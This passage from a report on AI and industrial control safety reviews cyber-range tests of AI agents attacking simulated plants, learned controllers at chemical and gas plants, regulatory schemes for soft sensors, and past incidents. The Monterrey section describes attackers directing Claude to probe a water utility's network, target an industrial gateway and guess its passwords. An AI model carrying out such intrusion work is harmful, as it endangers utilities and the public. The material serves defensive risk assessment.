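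AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range that represents a company network rather than a plant. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models worked without human help, but AISI had switched off their misuse safeguards, there were again no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

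*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI and a security firm had spent five months building the range. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The office IT that stopped a model in Cooling Tower in April is therefore much less of an obstacle now.

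Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used a more realistic model of a plant but a much weaker AI. In summer 2025, its researchers directed Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a water treatment plant, using a physical and digital replica it operates for CISA. The aim was to help defenders learn where a plant is vulnerable. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, reconstructing an attack took three hours, while PNNL estimated that the usual method would take several weeks.

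The PNNL researchers had given Claude ready-made tools and told it what kind of attack to imitate, so the test did not measure whether it could have attacked the plant alone. When a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, Claude showed some initiative by finding another known method. In its account, Anthropic does not state what access Claude started with or whether anyone was defending the replica.

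The consultancy Booz Allen came closest to testing physical effects. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. The agents navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised perimeter, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the same time for both breaching the network and manipulating equipment, so it is unclear whether the 16 minutes include the manipulation.

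It is also unclear whether anyone was defending Booz Allen's laboratory and whether the models' safeguards were on. The company has a commercial interest in the result. ExecutiveBiz reports that, together with the findings, Booz Allen introduced a product that plants false signals in a network to lure an attacker's AI away from real systems. The tests may still be sound, but an operator should ask for the test conditions before using the 16-minute figure in a risk assessment.

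The security company Frenos tested only whether models could plan an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a given objective. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered advanced succeeded 18 to 32 percent of the time, and the best openly downloadable model succeeded 36 percent of the time. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the lower-scoring ones were older or had refused the task.

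| Test | Starting access | Defenders | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, simulated industrial network | Inside the network | None | Not reported | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy, simulated company network | Initial access, and more through a setup error | None | Off | Every completed run by two models |
| PNNL, replica of a water plant | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Attack reconstructed in three hours, with ready-made tools |
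| Booz Allen, OT laboratory | Compromised perimeter | Unclear | Unclear | Every objective in eight scenarios |
| Frenos, planning only | Information about the target | None, since nobody carried out the plans | Unclear | About 90 percent for the best three of ten models |

### What carries over to a real plant

The results on skill and cost probably carry over best. A small waterworks may have chosen a low security level under IEC 62443 on the assumption that no expert would bother to attack it. That assumption is weak if a successful break-in costs $168. An attacker with few skills but a capable agent could do things that the standard expects only at level 3.

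Safeguards on public models provide some protection. AISI ran its tests with safeguards off, so its results do not show what an ordinary user could do. But nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that people download and run themselves. AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in 2025 and that the gap has since narrowed, though it does not expect the gap to predict how soon they will match the latest jumps in capability. Plants have no good reason to plan on a lag of more than a year.

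If an agent can get from the perimeter to the control network in about 15 minutes, it can finish its attack before the column's hourly flow balance has been calculated twice, and long before the next laboratory sample. Against an attack this fast, the column depends on protection that works without a human decision. The pressure trip shuts off the steam automatically, and an agent on the network cannot reach it if its circuit has no network connection. But the trip does not prevent impure product, so the controller also needs fixed limits on how far and how fast it can move the steam valve.

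The success rates apply least to real facilities, because the two AISI ranges had no defenders. A CISA exercise with human attackers suggests how much defenders can affect an attack. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's team gained initial access to both organisations it tested. Staff at the water facility quickly detected the intrusion and contained it, while staff at the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Two organisations are too few to generalise from, and an AI agent might move faster than CISA's team did.

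A real plant can also be more fragile than a laboratory. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. A test that counts only successful attacks misses this disruption. For the same reason, engineers should test attacks on a replica rather than on the running column.

Replicas used to be of limited use because specialists needed weeks to prepare each imitation attack. If the three hours PNNL needed are typical, a plant with access to a replica could repeat the same attacks whenever it changed its network or retrained its detector, and check whether the change had created a new vulnerability.

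## Evidence from plants that already rely on learned measurement and control

A laboratory test can expose a device to faults and attacks that no operator would allow on a running plant, but it rarely lasts long enough to include a winter, a maintenance shutdown and a change of feed. Evidence about how devices perform under those conditions has to come from working plants. Two companies, in Japan and Saudi Arabia, have let learned controllers move valves. US regulators accept a calculation in place of a gas analyser and some routine instrument calibrations.

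### A learned controller on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan. One of its columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Steam and waste heat both warm the column. Using more waste heat saves money, but the plant must also keep the column's liquid level steady, because fluctuations can spoil the product.

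Two valves affect both the level and heat use. The plant's staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they tried and failed to automate these valves with the ordinary control system and with advanced process control (APC), which typically uses a model of the process to coordinate several valves. Changing weather was one difficulty. Operators therefore set the valves by hand, judging how each movement would affect the level. They did this about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report on a 2026 talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura.

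The plant and Yokogawa, which supplies industrial control systems, began a joint project in August 2020. Their controller uses FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm learns to maximise a score called the reward. If the reward depended only on the steam saved, the controller could learn to ignore the liquid level, so engineers have to build their knowledge of the process into the reward.

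The project went through four stages:

1. The team built a simulator from the plant's own data, and the algorithm learned to move the two valves there.
2. Engineers examined the controller's actions. If they could not explain its behaviour, or if the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
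4. The controller then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic actions that stop or block equipment in unsafe conditions) stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

During the six months of review, the team gathered evidence from the real column at little risk, because operators could reject a bad move before it reached a valve. Neither company's account includes the share of recommendations that operators rejected, which would have been a useful measure of the controller's error rate.

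The AI first controlled the column directly in a trial from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Over 35 days (840 hours), the column made no off-specification product and no operator took over. But operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The absence of takeovers therefore depended partly on the answers they received.

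After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service and ran for most of a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and the composition of the feed changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use fell by 40 percent compared with manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. The percentage refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving across the whole column may be smaller. Manual control is a fair baseline for this plant because conventional automation had failed there, but the result doesn't show how much a learned controller would save on a column that already has good automatic control.

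Sakura reported in 2026 that the system had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model. According to the staff's account, however, a revised version went into service in April 2022, after the 35-day trial, so the trial and the later years are evidence about different versions. Yokogawa lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Both statements can be true if they refer to different shutdowns.

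The controller keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, and the staff are developing a new model to bring the deviation closer to 2 percent. They rate the current model as 100 percent reliable and plan to return to it if the new one performs poorly. Keeping the old version is a sensible precaution, but operators would still need to notice that the new one was worse.

Switching off the AI returns the column to its conventional control system. That system could not handle the two valves alone, so operators would presumably have to adjust them by hand again. They once did this every 15 minutes but have had little need to for four years. ENEOS could keep them in practice by running the column manually for a few shifts each year, though this would use some extra steam.

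The success at Yokkaichi is also weaker evidence for soft sensors than for learned control. An instrument can measure a column's liquid level continuously, so a bad valve movement shows up on the operator's screen within minutes. If a learned controller instead acted on the purity estimate in the running example, a mistake could go unnoticed until the next laboratory sample.

Yokogawa is now making the technology easier to buy. In November 2026, it announced CENTUM R7.02, a new version of its plant control system that includes AI Control and AI Estimation. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that AI Control runs inside the same controller as the ordinary control loops. AI Estimation is a soft sensor that runs on a separate station and displays how much each input contributes to its estimate. That display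 could help an operator see that a doubtful purity estimate depends mainly on one thermometer, though someone would still have to check the thermometer.

### Several controllers at a gas plant

The oil company Aramco uses the same algorithm for a larger task at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous, and carbon dioxide. In a typical acid gas removal unit, a solution of amines absorbs both gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Circulating more solution and using more steam cleans the gas more thoroughly but costs more.

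Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated learned controllers were running this unit. The company trained them on a simulator and assessed their reliability before connecting them to the plant. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process. They work through the plant's existing Yokogawa control system, CENTUM VP, so that the plant's safety functions still apply.

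In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent. Yokogawa also reports a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions, but gives no figures for either and does not state the length of the comparison period or the operating conditions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The most important missing figure is how much hydrogen sulphide remained in the treated gas, since a plant can save steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly. The steadier process suggests that the controllers did not save steam this way, but engineers would want the gas analysis to confirm it.

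Multiple controllers can also interfere with each other, which is not a risk with the single controller at Yokkaichi. If one controller reduces the steam while another increases the flow of amine, each changes the conditions the other has to respond to. Training them together on one simulator can help them coordinate their actions, but any error in the simulator will affect all of them. The phased introduction helped because engineers could find a problem in one section before they added the next.

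The figures from both plants come from the vendor and its customers, who have reasons to publicise a success. They also measure efficiency, which is much easier to demonstrate than safety. A 10 percent saving in steam can become clear within weeks, but weeks without a dangerous failure provide almost no evidence about a failure that might happen once in ten years.

### A model in place of a gas analyser

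US air pollution rules require many boilers and gas turbines to monitor the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust. The usual method is a gas analyser on the stack, but operators can instead use a predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS), a soft sensor that calculates emissions from other readings, such as fuel flow and temperature. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) sets out the tests a PEMS must pass. It allows both models based on physical principles and models fitted to data, but operators must make the training data for fitted models available.

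Training must be complete before the certification test begins. The operator then compares the model with an approved reference method at low, medium and high load. A system used only to report periods of excess emissions needs at least three runs at each load, or nine in all. One used to show continual compliance with a limit needs nine at each, or 27 in all. A run normally takes at least 21 minutes of sampling, so 27 runs take about nine and a half hours. Collecting 27 laboratory values at Slovnaft's usual rate would take more than three months.

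The main measure is relative accuracy:

$$\text{RA} = \frac{|\bar{d}| + t\,S_d/\sqrt{n}}{\overline{RM}} \times 100\%$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between the model and the reference method, $S_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences, $n$ is the number of runs, and $\overline{RM}$ is the average reference value. The factor $t$ allows for the small number of runs and is 2.306 when there are nine runs.

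Suppose a turbine emits 120 parts per million (ppm) at high load, and the model differs from the reference by 4 ppm on average, with a standard deviation of 6 ppm. The second term is then 4.6 ppm and the relative accuracy is 7.2 percent. The limit above 100 ppm is 10 percent, so the model passes. If the standard deviation were 12 ppm, the result would be 11 percent and the model would fail with the same average error, because the result rises with the spread of the errors as well as their average.

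The allowed error depends on the level of emissions. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023), which corrects a mistake in the specification, gives 20 percent between 10 and 100 ppm, and an average difference of 2 ppm below 10 ppm. If emissions are less than half the legal limit, the operator divides the error by that limit instead of the measured average. This makes the test easier for a clean source, where the same error is less likely to hide a violation.

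A system used for continual compliance must also pass three statistical tests. The first checks for bias at medium load, and the operator must correct the model's later estimates if there is any. The second, an F-test at each load, checks whether the model's results vary significantly more than the reference measurements. The third requires a correlation of at least 0.8 with the reference across all loads, which a model that always predicted the average could not achieve.

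After certification, the operator must compare the model with a portable analyser or the reference method every quarter, in at least three 30-minute runs. Once a year, a longer test of at least nine runs replaces the quarterly one. A system that passes all of these for a year can switch to a single mid-year check between annual tests, until it fails a test. EPA also requires full recertification after a failed audit or a change that could significantly affect emissions, such as turbine ageing or a new operating mode. The operator must complete it within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever ends first.

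The requirements for inputs are the most useful part for other soft sensors. Before certification, the operator must set a minimum and maximum for every input and justify them with data or calculations. If an input leaves its range, the estimate does not count as valid data, even if the instrument is working properly. The operator must check every input at least once a day, for example by comparing duplicate sensors. Many soft sensors replace a failed input with a calculated value, but here the operator needs permission to do so. The operator may use the model only for fuels that its training or tests have covered.

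Setting a separate range for each input still allows untested combinations of inputs, and the model can drift for up to three months between audits if the cause does not show up in its inputs. The operator also knows when an audit will take place and could tune the equipment beforehand, so unannounced comparisons would be stronger evidence. Still, these rules are far more specific than anything in the AI Act or CISA's guidance, and they have applied to systems installed since April 2009. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the specification in August 2026.

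The distillation column's engineers could borrow much of this approach. They could take nine extra laboratory samples at each of three feed rates before connecting the purity estimate to the steam valve, then repeat a smaller comparison every quarter. They would need stricter accuracy limits than those for a PEMS, because an error in the purity estimate moves a valve rather than affecting a report.

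### Fewer calibrations in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's safety system uses several pressure transmitters to measure the same quantity. Technicians normally calibrate them during refuelling shutdowns, but most of this work is unnecessary. The 2021 *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* includes data showing that about 90 percent of the transmitters hold their calibration for longer than one fuel cycle. It assesses online monitoring, a method that Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) developed to find the other 10 percent.

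The calculation uses no learned model. Software averages the readings of transmitters that measure the same quantity and calculates how far each one is from the average. If four transmitters read 155.0, 155.1, 154.9 and 156.2 bar, the average is 155.3 and the last one is 0.9 bar above it. With a limit of 0.8 bar, the software flags that transmitter for a calibration check at the next shutdown, and technicians can leave the other three alone. The faulty transmitter raises the average, which hides part of its error. Its reading is 1.2 bar above the average of the other three.

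The evidence the NRC reviewed included analyses of three common transmitter designs, which had identified 35 ways the transmitters can fail. Drift monitoring could detect 31 of them. Three of the other four were changes in the oil that fills each design, and the fourth was blocked passages that slow the response of one design. Conventional calibration does not test for these four either. A supplementary method that compares the rapid fluctuations of different transmitters can reveal a slow response.

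The best test of the method came from Sizewell B, a British plant that ran online monitoring and manual calibration side by side. The two agreed in 81.8 percent of cases. In 17.7 percent, the software flagged a transmitter that technicians then found to be sound, which wastes labour but does no harm. In the remaining 0.5 percent, manual calibration found a fault that the software had missed. The share is larger among faulty transmitters alone. If 10 percent of transmitters had drifted, the software would have missed about one in 20 of those. AMS argued that human mistakes during manual calibration would have introduced more errors than that.

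The regulator was more concerned about transmitters that drift together. If all four read 1 bar too high, their average also rises by 1 bar, so the software detects no deviation. AMS supplied comparisons for hundreds of transmitters that showed no shared drift, and Sizewell B had found none over many fuel cycles. The NRC still required technicians to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group by a fixed deadline, called a backstop, with shorter deadlines for groups at greater risk of shared drift.

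The draft assessment sets five conditions for a plant that wants to use the method:

- It must propose changes to its licensed operating rules.
- It must attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that other equipment caused it.
- If it has stopped testing how fast its transmitters respond, it must check that the justification for stopping still holds.
- It must explain how it will use the backstop.
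- It must state which limits it will use to flag drift.

The approval covers only certain kinds of pressure, level and flow transmitters, and the method does not replace functional tests of the safety channels. Technicians must also keep calibrating a transmitter on a fixed schedule if the plant cannot show that monitoring gives enough assurance at the pressure where the transmitter has to trip the reactor. This restriction matters for any safety device, because a transmitter may read correctly at normal pressure and still be wrong at the trip pressure, which normal operation never tests.

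The NRC accepted AMS's revised report to the extent set out in its final evaluation of August 11, 2021. Public money had supported the report, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023). An earlier approval in 2000 had come with 14 conditions. According to the department, the industry found a few of them too restrictive and expensive, and did not use the method. As a result, the early approval produced almost no operating experience in the United States, and data from Sizewell B later became an important part of the case.

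Vogtle was the first American plant to apply. Its operator, Southern Nuclear, proposed in 2022 to use the method at Units 1 and 2 (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2022), and AMS reports that the NRC approved it. AMS has since counted six reactor units with approval and 11 more that have applied. It estimates that a typical large reactor can avoid about 100 calibrations per fuel cycle, and that calibration intervals could stretch to 12 cycles or more, which is at least 18 years at 18 months per cycle. Longer intervals make the plant more dependent on the backstop to reveal a drift that all the transmitters share.

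### How the four arrangements differ

| Case | What the software may do | What limits it | Who checks it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials column | Moves two valves | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks | The plant and the vendor | Operators switch it off and return to conventional control |
| Fadhili gas plant | Controls the core of acid gas removal | The safety functions of the existing plant | Aramco and the vendor | The existing safety functions remain; the vendor does not describe the fallback |
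| Predictive emission monitoring | Reports emissions in place of an analyser | Tested ranges and fuels | The operator, with tests and audits that EPA prescribes | The data do not count, and a failed audit leads to recertification |
| Nuclear calibration monitoring | Selects the transmitters that technicians calibrate | Approved transmitter types and a backstop | The plant, under operating rules that NRC approves | A missed fault can remain until a later calibration reveals it |

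Among these systems, the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili have the most direct physical effect and the least outside scrutiny. Nobody outside the companies has published an assessment of them comparable to the tests for an emissions model, which does not control any equipment. This is partly because the rules have different purposes. Environmental regulators need honest emissions data, and nuclear regulators need working safety instruments. In a chemical plant, functional safety standards concentrate on the safety trip and treat the controller mainly as a possible cause of conditions that require a trip.

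That approach is sound as long as the trip is independent and the controller doesn't place more demands on it than the engineers assumed. Sakura described it as a principle that the AI at Yokkaichi was never the only safety barrier. Separate protection limits the harm a bad controller can do, but it doesn't show that the controller is good. To check the assumption about demands, the plant would have to record how often the controller reached its limits, operators intervened, and an alarm or interlock acted. The published accounts of the later years at Yokkaichi do not include these counts.

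Both American schemes also include a regular comparison with a reference the software does not control, which is a portable analyser for emissions and a calibration standard for transmitters. A learned controller has no equally simple reference, because there may be several good ways to move two valves, but the plant can still compare results. It could alternate several times between running the column for a week under the AI and a week under manual control, and measure the steam, the product quality and the number of alarms. This would separate the controller's effect from that of the season, which a comparison with an earlier year cannot do reliably.

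### What years of smooth operation prove

The learned controller at Yokkaichi has run for four years, through several winters and summers, daily changes in feed and regular maintenance. This shows that such a controller can cope with ordinary variation. Simulation could not have established this, because the simulator's designers might have left out a disturbance that matters. Operators have also kept the system switched on since the project team left, which had been a practical doubt.

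This record proves much less about rare failures. Even if the plant had run continuously with one unchanged model, four failure-free years would show with 95 percent confidence only that failures occur less often than about once in 16 months. It would take about 34 failure-free years to support a claim of no more than one dangerous failure in 11 years, the lowest rate IEC 61511 lets a plant assume for an ordinary controller. The staff's figure of 100 percent describes past performance and should not be used in a safety calculation.

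The absence of trips is equally weak evidence. Suppose the example column's pressure trip system acts on average once in ten years under conventional control. The chance of four years without a trip is then 67 percent. If a learned controller doubled the rate of dangerous pressure rises to one in five years, the chance would still be 45 percent. Four years without a trip would therefore hardly distinguish the two controllers, although the trip system would have to be twice as reliable with the learned one to keep the risk the same. Four years would probably be long enough to expose only a much worse controller. One that caused a dangerous pressure rise every two years on average would have a 14 percent chance of causing none in that time.

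Smooth operation also depends on the plant's other safeguards. If an operator adjusts the feed before a storm, or a rule-based limit stops a bad valve movement, the product stays within specification and the controller appears to have performed well. The same controller might do worse at a plant with less experienced staff or looser limits. The years of operation also may not have included the most dangerous conditions, such as a loss of cooling water or a false level reading sent by an intruder, in which case the record is no evidence of how the controller would respond to them.

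Pooling experience from many plants helps only when they use essentially the same device. Transmitters of one model share a design, so calibration data from dozens of reactors can support a common estimate of how they drift. Two learned controllers may use the same algorithm but be trained with different simulators, rewards and data. If Yokogawa sells AI Control to 100 plants, a year without incidents at any of them will be good evidence about the shared software, but weaker evidence about a controller that the 101st plant has just trained.

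Operators can learn faster from events that are more frequent than accidents. Suppose the column has a high-pressure alarm that sounds 12 times a year under conventional control, well before the pressure reaches the trip limit. If a learned controller doubled that rate, the chance of 12 or fewer alarms in the following year would be less than 1 percent, assuming the alarms occur independently. One year of alarm records could therefore reveal a change that four years without a trip would probably not reveal. The comparison is valid only if the plant keeps the same alarm limit, and it can't detect failures that bypass the alarm, such as a pressure transmitter that reads too low.

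## What accidents, real attacks and operator surveys show

A measurement and the protection behind it rarely fail together, so years of smooth operation reveal little about what happens when they do. Accident reports and attack investigations cover these failures. None of the four cases below involved an AI-driven sensor, but each sequence of events could also involve one.

### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

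Buncefield is a fuel depot north of London. Its Tank 912 held 6 million litres and had the same two layers as the distillation column in the running example. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room, and a separate switch near the top should have closed the pipeline valves if the level ever got that high. The official account is the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), by the British safety and environmental regulators who investigated the accident. It gives this sequence for the night of December 10 to 11, 2005:

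- **18:50.** A pipeline starts to deliver petrol to the tank.
- **03:05.** The gauge sticks. The screen shows a constant level while the tank keeps filling. All three level alarms use the same gauge, so none of them can sound.
- **05:37.** The tank overflows through vents in its roof. The switch does not react.
- **06:01.** Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignites the vapour, and the cloud explodes.

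More than 40 people were injured and the fire burned for five days, but nobody died. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies were convicted and ordered to pay a total of almost £10 million in fines and costs.

Both faults existed before that night. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever either stayed in the position that disabled the switch or could fall into it.

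The usual formula for the probability of failure on demand, $\lambda T/2$, assumes that every test leaves the device working. At Buncefield the test could disable the switch, so more frequent testing would not have helped.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices with unrelated faults, so a calculation based only on shared hardware would have treated them as independent. But the same contractor had installed one and maintained the other, and the site had no reliable record of faults in either. Two pressure transmitters on a column have the same weakness if one technician calibrates both from the same mistaken instructions.

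A simple residual check would have exposed the stuck gauge. The pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres an hour for much of the night and 900 towards the end. Even at the lower rate, about 90 cubic metres would have been unaccounted for after ten minutes of a constant reading, more than two hours before the tank overflowed. However, the supervisors could not see the pipeline's flow rate. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the installed version could already compare a tank's intended movement with its actual one, but apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912.

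A frozen gauge is easy to recognise once somebody looks at it. A soft sensor that takes the gauge as an input can hide the fault, because its other inputs keep the estimate changing. The plant therefore has to check each input for stuck values.

### Stuxnet: a recording in place of the readings

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, falsified readings by design, whereas the wrong reading on the screen at Buncefield was an accident. Neither Iran nor the attackers have published a technical account, so what outsiders know comes mainly from people who studied the code after its discovery in 2010, including analysts at the security company Symantec and the German engineer Ralph Langner.

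One version attacked the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed the valves through which gas left the centrifuges. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the recording, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators saw the same recording. A later version changed the speed of the rotors instead.

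A machine-learning detector that took its data from those controllers would not have helped, because the malware replayed genuine readings. A vibration sensor on the centrifuges with its own connection to the control room would have been more likely to reveal the attack, because the malware would have had to falsify that signal too.

Natanz also shows that malware can reach an isolated control network. The plant's network had no internet connection, but the malware is thought to have entered on removable drives or contractors' computers. A soft sensor on an isolated network creates a similar route, because someone has to carry each retrained model into the plant.

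### Triton: malware in the safety system

In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, targeted safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022, the US Justice Department charged an employee of a Russian government institute and alleged that the malware was designed to let the refinery run in an unsafe state while the safety system appeared to work normally.

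The attackers did not get that far, because their malware caused a fault in the safety controllers, which responded correctly by shutting down the plant. This happened twice, in June and in August. Investigators on the case have since said that the first shutdown looked like an equipment problem, and that the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. The second shutdown led to the discovery of the malware.

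These controllers accept new logic only when a physical key switch is in the "program" position, and staff at this plant had left it there. If the key had been in the "run" position, the attackers could still have reached the controllers over the network but could not have rewritten them in this way.

The column's trip is a hard-wired circuit that has no network connection and can't be reprogrammed. It would lose that advantage if engineers added a learned model, because the model would need updates, and for each one somebody would have to turn the key that lets the system accept new code. A plant that retrained the model every month would do this twelve times a year, and each time somebody could forget to turn the key back.

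Triton is also a reason for plants to treat an unexplained trip as a possible attack. Engineers tend to look for a failed component, restart and move on, because every hour of lost production is expensive. If the plant uses a learned model, they have one more harmless-sounding explanation, which is that the model made a mistake.

### Monterrey: commercial AI models as the attackers' tools

AI did play a part in the most recent case, but on the attackers' side. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown group broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed the utility's case for Gambit Security, the firm that had recovered the attackers' material. Its summary, Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, describes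 these steps:

1. In January 2026 the attackers got into the utility's office network. They told Anthropic's Claude to explore it.
2. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, a system that passes data between plant and office and offers monitoring and control through a web page. The attackers had not asked about industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target anyway.
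3. It noticed that the page was protected by a single password. It studied the vendor's documentation and compiled lists of default passwords and others that fitted the victim.
4. It ran an automated attack that tried these passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers ever got into the utility's operational technology.

The attackers used OpenAI's models mainly to process stolen data. Claude also wrote their main tool, a 17,000-line script, and kept revising it as parts failed. The techniques were old and publicly documented, but tools that would once have taken days or weeks to build were ready in hours. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gambit found that the AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, but that the attackers broke into several victims' systems by hand.

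Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its conclusion that plants need more monitoring deserves some caution. Its finding that the attack on the industrial side failed is more credible, because a successful attack would have helped its business more. In the same May 2026 account, Dragos also plays down the idea of AI disrupting infrastructure on its own, which it had not observed in real attacks. Newer models have since gone much further in laboratories, but Monterrey remains the best-documented case of real attackers using AI near a plant.

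The gateway is the part of this case most relevant to AI-driven sensors, because a model that runs in an office network or a supplier's cloud needs a similar one to get its data. If the model's estimate goes back to a controller, the link must carry data both ways. Each such sensor gives an intruder another target. Running the column's soft sensor inside the plant, with data flowing only outwards as CISA prefers, would avoid most of this exposure.

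### Why failures of AI-driven sensors rarely become public

Accident reports on AI-driven sensors would be better evidence than cases that didn't involve such sensors, but little has been published. In one of the few published examples of a problem in service, Slovnaft's gasoil sensor drifted and became less accurate, but there was no accident.

Few learned models move valves without a person in between, so there are few chances for a spectacular failure. Plants also have little reason to publish the failures that do occur. Regulators generally collect reports of fires, large releases and injuries, while a batch of impure product is left to the plant and its customer. Legal proceedings can delay the publication of even serious cases. Criminal proceedings kept the underlying causes of the Buncefield explosion out of the official reports until 2011, more than five years after it happened.

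When a protection system trips a process safely, the model error that caused the trip can go unnoticed. For example, if a purity estimate is too low, the controller adds steam until the column trips on high pressure. The log will record a high-pressure trip, and nobody will connect it with the model unless an engineer compares the estimate with the next laboratory sample.

Databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap, because they depend on press coverage and a drifting soft sensor does not make the news. For example, the Monterrey entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), is an AI-generated summary whose classification is based on a news article.

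The absence of reported accidents is weak evidence that these sensors are safe, because nobody knows how many sensors there are or what share of their failures becomes public. Suppose 1,000 soft sensors had each run for ten years without a published dangerous failure. If every such failure became public, this record would show with 95 percent confidence that a sensor fails dangerously less than once in about 3,300 years. If only one failure in 100 became public, the same record would be compatible with one dangerous failure per sensor every 33 years.

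### Official warnings in late 2026

Attacks are somewhat better documented, because government agencies publish warnings about them. On November 30, 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion automatically. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX and four others, and reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations in the United States. It does not say how many incidents there were. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Britain and Canada have published similar alerts.

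The FBI followed on December 5 with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which dates the campaigns back to at least October and describes them as worldwide, across several critical infrastructure sectors. "Super intelligence" here means AI; an executive order prescribes the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

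Neither agency describes an attack on a plant's controllers. The FBI's technical details concern login pages, cloud accounts and web applications. A water company counts as critical infrastructure even if intruders only reach its billing system, so these warnings are good evidence that attacks on these companies' office systems are increasing, but much weaker evidence of danger to their pumps. The Monterrey case shows how an attack can move from office systems towards plant equipment.

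CISA had already warned about attackers who use AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, according to a November report by an industry coalition, which The IT Nerd (2026) summarised in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. These scripts exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach from the internet.

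CISA likewise finds that the new tools make attackers faster and extend their reach but do not change their techniques. Its advice is therefore conventional: fewer systems on the internet, prompt updates, better logins and divided networks. In The IT Nerd's article, John Strand, who owns a security company, calls the coalition's recommendations good advice but says the industry needed them 15 or 20 years ago. He adds that operators cannot easily replace many old industrial systems and cannot isolate some of them without serious disruption.

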